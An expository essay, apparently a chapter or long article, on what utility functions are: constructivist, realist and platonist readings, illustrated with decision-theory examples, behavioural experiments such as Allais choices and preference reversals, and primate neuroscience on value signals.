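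A summary of Ruth's preferences doesn't explain why her choices are so consistent. A realist will suspect that something in Ruth keeps them that way. The constructivist can agree that the consistency must have causes but deny that they need to resemble utilities. The cause might be habit, or embarrassment at past inconsistencies. Guala accordingly leaves it to psychology to explain where human preferences come from, while choice theory uses those preferences to explain behaviour. Thoma (2021), in *Folk psychology and the interpretation of decision theory*, goes further and argues that even those who want everyday explanations, in terms of what people believe and desire, should interpret the preferences in decision models behaviourally. This is a minority position among philosophers. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, is surprised that revealed preference theory has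 survived so much criticism, let alone gained new philosophical defenders.

### When the numbers and the desires differ

Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, argue against the idea that we can learn what a person's utilities are from a representation theorem. They point out that a cash machine isn't a human bank teller, even though it can be represented as a tireless one.

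Their main example is Sherlock Holmes. Suppose Holmes maximises expected utility until a blow to the head gives him all the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences unchanged. He now wants to put Irene Adler in danger and knows how to do it, yet he prefers the action that keeps her safe, and takes it. Savage's theorem takes only his preferences into account, so it gives him the same probabilities and utilities as before the blow, even though these no longer describe what he believes or wants.

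One might object that no mind could be like that. Meacham and Weisberg answer that this objection adds to the theorem a claim about how desires and preferences are connected. They then consider five kinds of claim this could be.

| Reading | What it claims | Objection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Actual | People satisfy the axioms, and the numbers describe their beliefs and desires. | Experiments find systematic violations. |
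| Approximate | Both claims are roughly true. | Rival theories, such as cumulative prospect theory, fit the data better. |
| Counterfactual | If a person satisfied the axioms, the numbers would describe her beliefs and desires. | Nobody has evidence about such people. |
| Stipulative | "Utility" just means the number that the theorem supplies. | Nothing connects that number with what people want. |
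| Explicative | The number is a precise replacement for the everyday notion of desire. | Most people violate the axioms and would have no utilities, so it can't do the old notion's work. |

The first three are claims about psychology without enough evidence, and the last two avoid the need for evidence by changing the subject.

Some everyday behaviour is evidence against the first reading. Many people will drive across town to pay $40 instead of $50 for groceries, but not to pay $2,285 instead of $2,295 for a computer, even though the saving and the drive are the same. Diminishing returns to money can't explain this, since someone who has just spent over $2,000 should care slightly more about the next $10. Preference reversals are a bigger problem for constructivists, because they threaten even ordinal utility. In experiments by Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic, people chose a likely small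 prize over an unlikely large one and then put a higher price on the large one. If someone values the likely prize at $5 and the unlikely one at $7, yet chooses the likely one, her preferences, taken at face value, are circular.

We could rescue utility in the shopping case by supposing that people enjoy a good discount. Meacham and Weisberg reply that if utility includes every impulse and bias, it becomes "just the residue of preference once belief is factored out". They mean this as a criticism, but a constructivist could gladly accept it, since she never claimed that utilities were desires. In her sense, Holmes's utilities haven't changed, and the example shows only that his desires have.

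That reply is consistent, and it answers the Holmes case completely. It handles the experiments less well, since they leave many people without utilities of von Neumann and Morgenstern's kind. The constructivist can look for another summary, such as prospect theory, which has its own representation theorems. Guala argues that behavioural economists never rejected the idea of preferences as dispositions, only the traditional assumptions about their shape. But if a person's choices really form a cycle, no function will fit them, and a constructivist has to say that the person has no utility function over those options.

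### Whether a summary can guide a choice

In *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, Okasha (2015) argues that the mentalistic reading of utilities, on which they are psychologically real, is better for describing how people choose. But he argues that normative decision theory, which concerns how people ought to choose, requires the behaviouristic reading, on which utilities merely represent preferences.

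Suppose Ruth's brain does contain strengths of desire: 10 for the beach, 5 for the museum and 0 for home. She is still indifferent between the museum and a 70 per cent chance of the beach, although the lottery satisfies 7 units of desire on average and the museum only 5. The axioms give no reason to think her indifference is a mistake. She may satisfy all of them, in which case the function with 0.7 for the museum represents her preferences perfectly. Someone who defends expected utility by defending the axioms has therefore defended maximising that function, and would need another argument to show that Ruth should maximise the average satisfaction of her desires.

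Meacham and Weisberg accept the gap but draw the opposite conclusion. They imagine Jones, who pours a glass of old whisky down the sink even though drinking it has the highest expected utility, measured by what he actually believes and desires. He has broken none of the axioms as long as his preferences match those of some possible maximiser. If we define his utilities by his preferences, the advice to maximise them is empty, since anyone who has such utilities already maximises them.

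Constructivists can retreat to the claim that people ought to choose *as if* they were maximising expected utility. Meacham and Weisberg object that this says only that our preferences should satisfy the axioms, which we assumed at the start. Their objection seems too quick, because it isn't obvious that completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence together require a single set of numbers. Someone who accepts all four may be surprised to learn that her choices in Allais's lotteries break one of them. She can use the theorem to find the conflict, but not to decide which preference to change.

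Ruth might also use some of her preferences to settle the rest. If she is sure about the museum and the 70 per cent lottery but confused by the friend's offer, she can use the first two to calculate an answer to the third. Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, doubts that this works in general. It is not obvious that someone whose preferences violate the axioms has a consistent core of preferences from which to extract the numbers. Even if she does, it is unclear why the core should correct her other preferences rather than the reverse. Ruth's reason may be that she is sure of the core and unsure of the rest, but a utility function does not represent that confidence.

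Easwaran tries to support expected utility from the opposite direction, starting with probabilities and utilities and deriving the preferences they require. He rejects the familiar argument that maximisers do better in the long run, because a good series of choices can contain bad ones and no finite series guarantees a good result. He instead begins with cases where one act is clearly better and uses indifference between acts to extend the verdict to other cases. If you ought to prefer A to B and be indifferent between B and C, you ought to prefer A to C.

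Ruth can choose the museum or a coin flip between the beach and home. The museum yields a utility of 0.7 however the coin lands, and the flip yields 1 on heads and 0 on tails. Suppose that moving utility from one outcome to an equally likely one does not change an act's value. The flip is then as good as an act that yields 0.5 either way. The museum yields more than that act on both heads and tails, so Ruth ought to prefer the museum to the flip. This preference follows from the utilities, without assuming that her preferences are consistent. Easwaran shows that, with some natural assumptions, a theory built this way yields all the preferences of classical expected utility theory and more. It can also handle some gambles of unlimited value that the standard axioms exclude.

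The transfer is the controversial step in the example. Someone who thinks that risk itself counts against an act will deny that a coin flip between 1 and 0 is as good as a certain 0.5. Easwaran offers only minor support for the resulting theory, and builds it so that others can replace the parts they reject. He also needs utilities that don't depend on preferences, and his construction doesn't include a way to find them. He hasn't shown that such utilities exist, but he has shown how expected utility could govern preferences if they did, which weakens the claim that normative theory must be constructivist.

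### Preferences about choices that never arise

If constructivism is right, Ruth can have a utility function even if no mind has ever encoded its numbers, but she must have preferences for it to describe.

This raises a problem because most of the preferences the theorem needs concern choices Ruth will never face, between lotteries she has never considered. Broome (1999), in *Ethics out of Economics*, discusses a definition common in economics that seems to supply these preferences, on which a person prefers A to B if she would choose A when given a choice between them. If these dispositions are orderly enough, some function represents them, and economists usually take it to be the agent's true utility function (Schwarz, *Objects of revealed preference*). On this account, Ruth has her preferences even while she is asleep, just as a glass is fragile while it stands in the cupboard.

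We have to repair the definition before we can use it to derive the 0.7, because it leaves no room for indifference. Broome recalls Buridan's donkey, which starves between two equally good bales of hay. A person would pick one, and by the definition would therefore prefer it. We can avoid this problem by finding the chance of the beach at which Ruth switches from the museum to the lottery. If she would choose the museum at any chance below 70 per cent and the lottery at any chance above it, then she is indifferent at 70 per cent, whichever she happens to pick there.

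A harder difficulty is that an offer may create the preference it was supposed to reveal. Ruth might never have compared a 40 per cent chance of the beach with a 60 per cent chance of the museum until someone asked her to, and her answer might depend on which was mentioned first. In that case, before she was asked, she had a disposition to form a ranking but did not yet have one. It is even less clear what she would choose if someone offered her one of Savage's impossible acts, such as the wet stroll in dry weather.

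Constructivists must base Ruth's utility function on her actual dispositions to choose, even if the choices never come up. Preferences she merely might have had are not enough, because she might have had any of the thirteen rankings of the three days, and every list of numbers would then count as her utility function, including one that reverses her actual ranking. Constructivists also cannot simply appeal to the preferences she would have if she satisfied the axioms. She could come to satisfy them by changing her mind about one lottery or about another, and different changes would give the museum different utilities.

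## The view that utility is a quantity in the mind

Constructivists leave it to psychology to explain why Ruth's choices fit together. Realists about utility explain this by proposing that Ruth wants each outcome to some degree, believes to some degree that each act will bring it about, and prefers some acts to others because of these desires and beliefs. On this view, the museum's 0.7 measures how much she wants to go there compared with the beach and home, and her indifference at 70 per cent is one of the effects of that desire.

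### What strengths of desire would explain

Ramsey already thought of people in this way in 1926. He took a degree of belief to be a causal property, roughly how far the believer is prepared to act on the belief. He argued that it couldn't be the intensity of a feeling, because people feel almost nothing about the things they take for granted. He also assumed that a person's desires and opinions together determine what she does, though he considered this only a useful approximation, like Newton's mechanics.

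Suppose Ruth wants the beach with a strength of 10, the museum with 7 and home with 0. Then she gets sunburnt, and her desire for the beach falls to 8. She now needs an 87.5 per cent chance of the beach, up from 70, before she will give up the museum for it. Her friend's lottery used to score 7.5 against the museum's 7, but now it scores 0.4 × 8 + 0.5 × 7 = 6.7, so she turns it down. The change in this one desire has altered infinitely many preferences, in ways we can calculate. A constructivist can describe the new preferences with a new function, but the description of her old preferences doesn't imply that they would change together.

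Realists can also ascribe utilities to someone whose preferences are too coarse to determine them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a thousand cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the one before. Someone who dislikes sugar can't taste the difference between neighbouring cups and is indifferent between them, yet she prefers the first cup to the last. Her indifference isn't transitive, so no utility function represents these preferences exactly. A realist can say that she wants each cup slightly less than the previous one, and that the differences are too small to produce a preference until they add up.

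Daniel Hausman, in *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* (2012), argues that preferences and beliefs jointly cause choices and so explain them. Dietrich and List defend the reality of such states by appealing to scientific practice. Scientists provisionally accept the existence of whatever their best theories require. The standard theory of particle physics, for example, required the Higgs boson before anyone had detected one. The best economic theories of choice require something that plays the role of preferences and beliefs, so we should accept that people have states that play these roles unless we have reason to doubt those theories. Playing these roles is a mark of a mental state.

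Critics think this makes it too easy to have mental states. Guala suspects that if playing the right role is enough, mentalism is such a weak claim that it is hard to see why economists have fought over it. *Functionalism and the role of psychology in economics* (2020) objects that hypotheses about such roles amount to hypotheses about input–output dispositions, which many behaviourists accept anyway. Realists about utility avoid this objection by making the stronger claim that there is a quantity inside Ruth that we could in principle find, and that her preferences would change if we altered it.

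The argument from scientific practice gives only limited support to that stronger claim. By Dietrich and List's test, a theory is committed only to what appears in every acceptable version of it. Ruth's museum has a utility of 0.7 in one acceptable version and 3.8 in another, so the theory is committed to neither number. It might be committed to the pattern the versions share, such as the 3 to 7 ratio of the gaps, and structural realists such as Edward Elliott claim only that the mind contains some structure of this kind.

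### Why only evidence can settle it

No theorem can show that Ruth has strengths of desire. A twin who has none could simply copy whatever Ruth chooses. If Ruth's choices satisfy the axioms, so do the twin's, and von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem gives both women a utility of 0.7 for the museum. The difference between them appears only when something changes, because both women choose differently if Ruth gets sunburnt but not if the twin does.

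Realists need utility to be a cause of what people do, and we have to observe people or intervene to find causes. The utility function's existence as a mathematical object isn't enough, because a function with the reverse ranking exists in the same way, and neither makes anyone go to the beach.

Dietrich and List themselves insist that the form of the right theory is an empirical matter. Kant assumed that space must be Euclidean, and general relativity showed otherwise. Dietrich and List see no better reason than Kant had to assume in advance that people maximise a single function. Herbert Simon proposed that people look for an option that is good enough, and Gerd Gigerenzer that they rely on fast rules of thumb. If a theory of this kind turned out to be the best, the argument from scientific practice would no longer give us a reason to believe in utilities.

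Choices alone may not be enough to decide between such theories. Dietrich and List discuss Amartya Sen's example of a polite dinner guest who takes the medium apple when offered a large, a medium and a small one, but takes the small apple when the large one is gone. No ranking of the apples alone fits both choices. The guest may have a more complicated ranking, in which taking the largest available apple is a bad outcome, or may follow a rule of politeness without ranking anything. Both explanations fit these choices, but they can lead to different predictions about how the guest would explain them or behave in other situations.

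### The Allais choices

If desires cause preferences by way of expected utility, people's preferences should roughly satisfy the axioms. A theory of what causes people's actual preferences also has to explain the violations, even if they are errors for the agent to correct, as some theorists hold.

In a study published in 1979, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky gave 72 people Allais's choices, with the same prizes as in the table of a hundred tickets. The prizes were imaginary sums in Israeli pounds, and the sure 2,400 was most of a typical family's monthly income. In the first choice 82 per cent took the safe lottery B, and in the second 83 per cent took C. These choices test the independence axiom, which implies that anyone who prefers B to A also prefers D to C.

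Random mistakes are a poor explanation of this result. If everyone obeyed the axiom and picked the wrong lottery equally often in both choices, the share choosing B would equal the share choosing D, but 82 per cent chose B and 17 per cent chose D. Changing tastes don't explain it either, since every utility function that favours B also favours D.

Realists may reply that people would regret turning down a sure prize. That is a claim about their feelings, which we could test by other means. If realists redescribed the outcomes without independent evidence, no result could count against the axiom. Realists can also keep the utilities and give up the rule for combining them. Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory replaces each probability with a decision weight. If Ruth gives a 70 per cent chance a weight of only 0.55, her indifference implies that the museum's utility is 0.55. The experiment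 therefore counts against the claim that people combine their desires by expected utility, but not against the claim that desires have strengths.

The size of the effect also depends on the experiment's design. Pavlo Blavatskyy, Andreas Ortmann and Valentyn Panchenko reviewed 81 experiments in 2022 and found that the Allais pattern was much more likely with large imaginary prizes and that some designs reversed it.

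### Preference reversals

Lichtenstein and Slovic's experiment of 1971 is harder for realists to explain. They gave 173 students six pairs of bets. In one pair, the first bet offered a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1, and the second offered a 33 per cent chance of winning $16 and a 67 per cent chance of losing $2. On average the bets pay almost the same, $3.95 and $3.94. The students chose a bet from each pair and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. 127 of the students (73 per cent) put a higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the likely win. Most students never made the opposite reversal, so noise is again a poor explanation. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried in 1979 to show that the effect would disappear under better controls, including real payments, but it persisted.

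The reversals violate transitivity only if the prices reflect people's preferences. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman tested that assumption in 1990 by also offering people a choice between each bet and a sure sum that lay between their two prices, such as $6 for someone who had priced the long shot at $7 and the likely win at $5. Someone who takes the $6 over the long shot has overpriced it, so her choices needn't be circular. Such overpricing explained about two thirds of the reversals, while circular choices explained only about a tenth.

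The axioms hold in most of these cases, but the underlying assumption that each person has a single ranking does not. People seem to give different rankings depending on how we ask. A realist can answer that the question distorts the measurement, as sunlight distorts a thermometer reading. For example, someone who has to name a price in dollars may start from the $16 prize and adjust too little. Lichtenstein and Slovic thought instead that people have no prior value to report and construct a preference when asked. To defend the realist's answer, we would need a method that reliably gives the true value, and a reason to trust it that doesn't depend on the values it gives.

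### Tversky's circles

Tversky tried in 1969 to produce circular choices directly, with the following gambles. Each gamble paid nothing if the player lost.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average payment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Tversky showed the chances as black sectors of a disc, which made neighbouring gambles look almost equally likely to win. People who ignore such small differences will choose the larger prize, taking a over b, b over c, c over d and d over e. But the difference in chances between a and e is easy to see, so they may choose e over a. Tversky tested 18 students, picked out eight who seemed prone to this circular pattern, and had them compare every pair 20 times over several weeks. Most of the eight usually followed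 the pattern. Because they were selected for it, the study doesn't show how common such people are.

Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober argued in 2011 that majority choices are the wrong thing to test. The three friends who voted on Saturday's trip had a circular majority although each had a transitive ranking, and one person could produce the same result if her ranking changed from day to day. Any single ranking agrees with at most two of the three steps in "beach over museum, museum over home, home over beach", so however much her ranking changes, the frequencies of these three choices can't add up to more than 200 per cent. A changing ranking could therefore explain her making each choice two thirds of the time, which adds up to 200 per cent, but not 90 per cent of the time, which adds up to 270.

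Regenwetter and his colleagues repeated the experiment with 18 people and updated prizes, and found that shifting but transitive rankings fit almost everyone's choices. Michael Birnbaum objected that their statistical test treats a person's repeated choices as independent of one another. If Regenwetter's conclusion is right, the realist can keep transitivity but not a stable ranking. A person would have a utility function at each moment, but it could change from one choice to the next.

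### Value signals in the brain

Neuroscientists have looked for utilities more directly. In 2006 Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad reported recordings from the orbitofrontal cortex, an area just above the eyes, in monkeys choosing between juices. *Categorical encoding of decision variables in orbitofrontal cortex* (2019) describes a version of the task. Two groups of coloured squares appear on a screen, one on each side. The colour stands for the type of juice and the number of squares for the amount. The monkey chooses a group by looking at it and gets that juice. If the monkey is as likely to take one drop of juice A as three drops of juice B, the experimenters infer that a drop of A is worth three of B to that monkey.

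Padoa-Schioppa and Assad recorded about 930 neurons. Roughly half responded to the task, and about four fifths of the responses tracked the value of one of the juices on offer, the value of the juice the monkey chose, or which juice it chose. The value signals didn't depend on which side a juice appeared on or which way the monkey moved its eyes, so they weren't just preparations for a movement.

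Later experiments linked such signals more closely to preference. In *Reward-specific satiety affects subjective value signals in orbitofrontal cortex*, Pastor-Bernier, Stasiak and Schultz (2021) offered monkeys pairs of drinks. As the monkeys became sated on one drink faster than the other, their choices shifted, and the neural signals shifted to match. This is much like Ruth's sunburn, and a realist would predict the result. *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* (2023) reports that, in scans of people, the same brain regions respond to the value of money, smells, faces and natural scenes, but it then questions whether there is a common currency.

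Grabenhorst, Schultz and Ferrari-Toniolo (2026), in *Value coding by primate amygdala neurons complies with the continuity axiom*, looked for a neural counterpart of the procedure that gave Ruth's museum its 0.7. From two monkeys' choices, they found the chance of a large reward that was as good as a sure medium one. In a separate task without choices, one picture showed a monkey the chance of a juice reward and a later picture showed its size. Neurons in the amygdala, a region deep in the brain, responded about equally to the combinations that the monkeys' choices had shown to be equally good. Any signal that rises smoothly with the chance of a reward will reach the matching level at some chance, so continuity alone would prove little. The result is informative because the signals matched where the monkeys were indifferent between the options.

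These are still correlations. *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices* (2022) reports that weak electrical stimulation of the area in monkeys disrupted the comparison of values without changing the values of the offers, which suggests that the signals help to produce the choice. But *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* (2018) reports that rats chose normally with the middle part of the area switched off. The two studies tested different species and different parts of the area, so their results don't strictly conflict, but the rat result shows that at least one candidate region isn't needed for normal choice.

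### Choosing without values

Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv made the fullest case against the standard interpretation in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex* (2021). They define value as a single number for an item's worth, on one scale for all types of goods. They accept that the brain can compute such numbers when it has to, but doubt that it normally does.

Hayden and Niv argue partly that value is hard to separate from the things that accompany it. A monkey offered a better juice also pays more attention, moves more vigorously and learns more from the result. Neurons might also signal which juice is coming rather than how much it is worth. With three juices in an experiment, some cells that distinguish them will happen to fire most for the best and least for the worst. Hayden and Niv suggest testing whether neurons respond to two offers of 0.1 ml of juice together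 as they do to a single offer of 0.2 ml. The test is fair because it assumes only that the same total is worth the same, not that 0.2 ml is worth twice as much as 0.1 ml. They knew of nobody who had tried it. In *Identity-specific reward expectations in orbitofrontal cortex guide goal-directed choices*, Witkowski, Henein and colleagues (2026) have since found that expectations about which reward is coming, read from human brain scans, predict people's choices. This makes it more pressing to check whether apparent value signals are really signals of which reward is coming.

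Hayden and Niv also show how an animal could learn to choose well without storing a value for each option. In the actor–critic model, the critic learns how much reward to expect in a situation. The actor becomes more likely to repeat an action that leads to more reward than expected, and less likely to repeat one that leads to less. Suppose four actions yield 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. The actor may end up with weights of 0, 0, 1 and 0. It always makes a best choice, but its weights no longer indicate that the fourth action is as good as the third, or that the second is better than the first.

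*Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) replies that models of this kind still need a representation of value. The critic, for example, has to predict reward on some scale. But a prediction for a whole situation doesn't give a utility for each outcome. *Do bots feel bad?* (2026), a paper on feelings in language models, reports that the philosopher Chandra Sripada distinguishes two ways an animal may use a common scale of value: to learn from a reward, or to decide what to do. The actor–critic model needs such a scale only for learning.

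The most direct recent challenge concerns options with several features. Perkins and Rich (2025), in *Orbitofrontal cortex computes gaze-dependent comparisons between attributes rather than integrated values*, had two monkeys choose between drinks that differed in sweetness and in the chance of getting them. Each feature was shown by a separate coloured bar, and for some colours a taller bar meant a worse value. The monkeys made more mistakes when the two options' bars for the same feature followed opposite rules, but not when the bars within a single option did. This suggests that they compared sweetness with sweetness and chance with chance.

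The neural recordings were consistent with this. Of the 322 neurons that Perkins and Rich recorded, only about 10 per cent at any time combined both features of the chosen drink, and almost none combined both features of the rejected one. Between 20 and 30 per cent responded to a single feature. When the monkey looked at one feature, the signal rose with that feature's value and fell with the value of the matching feature of the other drink.

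The monkeys' choices could still fit a utility function. Perkins and Rich found that the animals added the two features, whereas expected utility theory requires multiplying value by probability. Suppose one drink has 4 points for sweetness and 2 for the chance of getting it, while another has 2 and 5. We can add each drink's points and compare the totals, 6 and 7. Or we can compare the drinks one feature at a time, which puts the first drink 2 points ahead on sweetness and 3 behind on chance, and then add the differences. Both methods favour the second drink by one point. If the brain uses the second method, "sweetness plus chance" still represents the choices perfectly, although nothing in the brain has worked out either total.

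Hayden (2025), in *Compare first, evaluate later*, takes this as evidence against the long-standing assumption that the brain evaluates each option before comparing them, and suggests that bringing all the information about an option together in one place may be too demanding. But he leaves open how the brain decides whether one drink's extra sweetness makes up for its extra risk. It might look at only the more important feature, or it might put the two differences on a common scale, in which case something like utility returns at a later stage.

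### A signal, a passing value and a standing function

The claim that the brain "encodes value" can mean that some neural activity correlates with what an animal prefers, that the brain works out a value when an option comes up, or that it contains a standing function that assigns a value to every outcome. Evidence for a correlation is often presented as if it supported the other two.

The correlation is well established in several species and by several methods. Hayden notes that researchers have now found value signals in nearly every part of the brain. Realists need more than a correlation, though, because a signal can track Ruth's preferences without causing them.

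There is also good evidence that brains sometimes compute a value for an option. The clearest example is the amygdala neurons, which responded even when the monkeys had no choice to make, so the computation doesn't require a decision. But the monkeys had trained for a year and a half or more on a few pictures and amounts of juice. Perkins and Rich's experiment suggests that choosing between options with several features can work differently. *Subjective Values in Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (2026), a systematic review, lists whether choice always requires an integrated value as an open question.

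No experiment has found a standing utility function. Ruth's brain couldn't store a separate number for each of infinitely many lotteries, but it could contain a rule that produces the right number on demand, just as someone who can add doesn't need to memorise every sum. Such a rule should give the museum the same value whatever else is on offer and however we ask. Preference reversals count against such a rule, unless prices are a bad measure. So do some neural results, such as a 1999 experiment described by Hayden and Niv in which neurons responded weakly to a reward when the alternative was better and strongly to the same reward when the alternative was worse. A realist can answer that the neurons only rescale, as we do when we change Ruth's 0 and 1, and some later recordings were more stable. But if the scale changes with every pair of options, we can't tell from the signals alone how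 an outcome in one pair compares with an outcome in another.

Stefano Palminteri and colleagues tested that kind of comparison with people in 2015. Participants learned which of two symbols was more likely to bring a reward and, separately, which of two others was less likely to bring a punishment. They then chose between the worse rewarding symbol and the better punishing one. The rewarding symbol was the better choice, since it sometimes brought a reward and the other sometimes brought a punishment, but people tended to choose the punishing one. They had apparently learned how each symbol compared with its partner, not its value on a scale common to all four. Ruth has known the beach and the museum for years, so their value to her may be more stable than that of a symbol learned in a laboratory. But nobody has shown such stability across anything like the range of outcomes a utility function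 has to cover.

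## The view that utility functions exist as abstract objects

On one view, Ruth's utility function would exist even if no brain contained it, just as the number 7 would. Her function is the set of three pairs (beach, 1), (museum, 0.7) and (home, 0). In standard set theory, any two things form a pair and any three pairs form a set. Anyone who believes in sets, the three numbers and the three outcomes should therefore believe in the function too, whatever Ruth prefers and whether or not anyone thinks of it.

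### Why believe in the pairs

The best-known argument for believing in numbers comes from the German logician Gottlob Frege. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Platonism in the Philosophy of Mathematics* illustrates it with two sentences from John Burgess, "Evelyn is prim" and "Eleven is prime". They seem to have the same form. The first can't be true unless Evelyn exists, so the second can't be true unless eleven exists. Since eleven is prime, the number eleven exists.

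One might accept this and add that numbers are ideas in our heads. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Platonism in Metaphysics* summarises several of Frege's objections to this view. There are infinitely many numbers but only finitely many ideas. If numbers were ideas, 4 would no longer be greater than 2 once we had all died. We would also have to survey people's minds to find out whether there is a prime between 10,000,000 and 10,000,020, but we can calculate that 10,000,019 is prime. The objection about infinity applies directly to utility. The function that gives every lottery its expected utility contains infinitely many pairs, and Ruth has thought about hardly any of them.

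The pairs also contain outcomes, which are not mathematical objects. Ruth will spend Saturday in only one of the three places, so two of the outcomes will never happen, and it is unclear what their pairs contain. A platonist can answer that outcomes are propositions, such as the proposition that Ruth goes to the beach, and many platonists think propositions are abstract objects too. This answer is reasonable, but it requires believing in propositions as well as numbers.

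### Platonists, structuralists and nominalists

Platonists accept the argument as it stands. Their main difficulty is explaining how we could know about objects that have no effects. Mark Balaguer's answer is plenitudinous platonism, the view that every mathematical object that could exist does exist. Any consistent description then fits something, so mathematicians only have to avoid contradicting themselves. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mathematical Nominalism* points out that this works only if our descriptions refer to the objects they fit, and not to others they would misdescribe.

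For Ruth's three days, ordinary set theory already includes every utility function that Balaguer's view does. Every assignment of real numbers to the days is a function, so we can easily know that a given utility function exists. Knowing this is also uninformative, because we would have been equally right about any other assignment.

Structuralists think that mathematics is about patterns, and that the objects in a pattern have no features beyond their places in it. Paul Benacerraf gave the classic argument in 1965. Mathematicians can build the number 2 out of sets in different ways, such as {∅, {∅}} or {{∅}}, where ∅ is the set with no members. Arithmetic works equally well with either, so it can't determine which of them the number 2 really is. The museum's utility raises the same problem, since 0.7 on one scale and 3.8 on another describe Ruth equally well.

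A structuralist therefore needs to say what exists in place of any particular list of numbers. Aryal (2025), in *Coordinate-Free Utility Theory*, offers a candidate called the ledger group, which consists of trades between options and assigns no utility to any option. Moving from home to the museum is the trade [museum] − [home], and Ruth favours it because she prefers the museum. She also favours [beach] − [museum]. Adding the two trades cancels the museum and leaves [beach] − [home]. The ledger group contains all such sums and differences, along with a record of which trades Ruth favours, and options count as the same if she is indifferent between them.

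Utility functions measure the trades. A function, written here as a list of numbers, is admissible if it never gives a negative value to a trade that Ruth favours. Her ranking therefore admits every list in which the beach scores at least as high as the museum and the museum at least as high as home. That includes 1, 0.7, 0 and 1, 0.1, 0, and even 5, 5, 5. Aryal calls the set of all admissible functions the dual cone. A constant list like 5, 5, 5 doesn't reflect Ruth's preferences, but the whole cone preserves them, because the museum scores at least as high as home in every list and higher in some.

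Aryal also writes that complete preferences would shrink the cone to a single ray, meaning one function and its positive multiples. That claim is about an example with two goods that allows only continuous linear functions, and it doesn't apply to Ruth. Her ranking of the three days is complete, yet the cone still contains lists with very different gaps between the numbers. To narrow it, we would have to add what she told us about lotteries, for instance as the rule that ten museum days trade evenly for seven beach days and three days at home. The lists that satisfy this rule are 1, 0.7, 0, its positive affine transformations, and the constant lists.

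With that rule added, a structuralist can say that the pattern of trades is what exists, and that 0.7 and 3.8 are two readings of it. *Coordinate-Free Utility Theory* similarly concludes that real-valued utility functions "are not fundamental entities". But the ledger group also exists for someone whose preferences are circular, like the woman with the three boxes of ornaments. She can get from any box to any other through trades she favours, so the construction treats all three as equal, and the resulting mathematical object no longer represents her preferences.

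Hartry Field denies that there are any mathematical objects. In his view Ruth has no utility function, and strictly speaking there are no prime numbers between 10 and 20 either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nominalism in the Philosophy of Mathematics* (2013) explains that he can still agree with mathematicians in practice by saying that there are such primes *according to arithmetic*, much as there is a talking rabbit according to *Alice in Wonderland*.

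Field then has to explain why false mathematics is so useful. In *Science Without Numbers* (1980) he restated Newton's theory of gravity using comparisons, such as "this point lies between those two" and "these two distances are equal". He proved that these comparisons have the same structure as the usual numbers, whatever units we choose, a result called a representation theorem. He also argued that good mathematics is conservative. If we add mathematics to facts about the physical world, we can't derive any physical facts that didn't already follow, but the derivations are shorter.

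Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem can play the same role for Ruth. The axioms and her indifference at 70 per cent already imply that she will accept her friend's lottery, and her utilities only shorten the derivation. But the lotteries still contain numbers, such as the 70 per cent, and critics have raised a similar problem for Field about the probabilities in quantum mechanics. A nominalist about utility would have to start without numerical probabilities, perhaps from Savage's comparisons between bets. If that can be done, platonists and nominalists will agree about everything Ruth would choose and disagree only about whether the function that fits her choices is real.

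### Morality as an unfinished computation

If mathematical truths don't depend on anyone thinking of them, some truths about value might not either. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes mainly about artificial intelligence, argued for this in a 2008 series of essays. He proposed that morality is an abstract computation whose output is what a person should do.

He begins with a rectangle of pebbles, 19 by 103. You can count the pebbles along two sides, go home, and calculate that there are 1,957 in total. Similarly, someone might see a slave being whipped and think nothing of it, then go home, imagine being the slave, and conclude that slavery is wrong. In both cases, the person has everything needed to reach the answer before reaching it.

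Yudkowsky compares moral agreement to two calculators multiplying 19 by 103. We expect them to display the same number, even if they work differently and we don't know what the number is. People who think separately about a moral question also reach the same conclusion more often than chance would explain, and he takes this as a sign that they are asking the same question.

Suppose a cosmic ray hits one calculator and it displays 1,959. The calculator still obeys the laws of physics, and its output is wrong only as an answer to the question we had in mind. We can't make another calculator the standard of correctness, because any of them might fail too. If most calculators display 1,957, that is good evidence that the answer is 1,957, but their agreement doesn't make it the answer.

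Some questions have answers that no physical process could reach by brute force. Yudkowsky's example is a Goodstein sequence. To build one, you write a number using powers of 2 (in the exponents as well), change every 2 to a 3, and subtract 1. You then write the result using powers of 3, change every 3 to a 4, subtract 1, and so on. Starting from 4, which is 2², this gives 3³ − 1 = 26, then 41, then 60. The numbers keep growing for an immensely long time, but Reuben Goodstein proved in 1944 that every such sequence eventually reaches 0. Starting from 4, the number of steps this takes has more than 121 million digits.

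Yudkowsky imagines starting a Goodstein sequence with the number of pebbles in a line, and asks whether it would ever stop. He thinks the question has an answer, although there aren't enough pebbles in the universe to play the sequence out. By Goodstein's theorem, the sequence always stops, however many pebbles are in the line. The number of steps it takes would be a better example, because that does depend on the number of pebbles.

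The last step concerns a bomb with a red wire and a green wire. You should cut whichever wire disarms it, but neither wire has a physical property of being the one to cut. In Yudkowsky's view, "should" refers to a procedure that takes in the state of the world and outputs an action. Nobody has carried out this procedure or could write it down in full, but he thinks its output is as definite as the value of 19 × 103.

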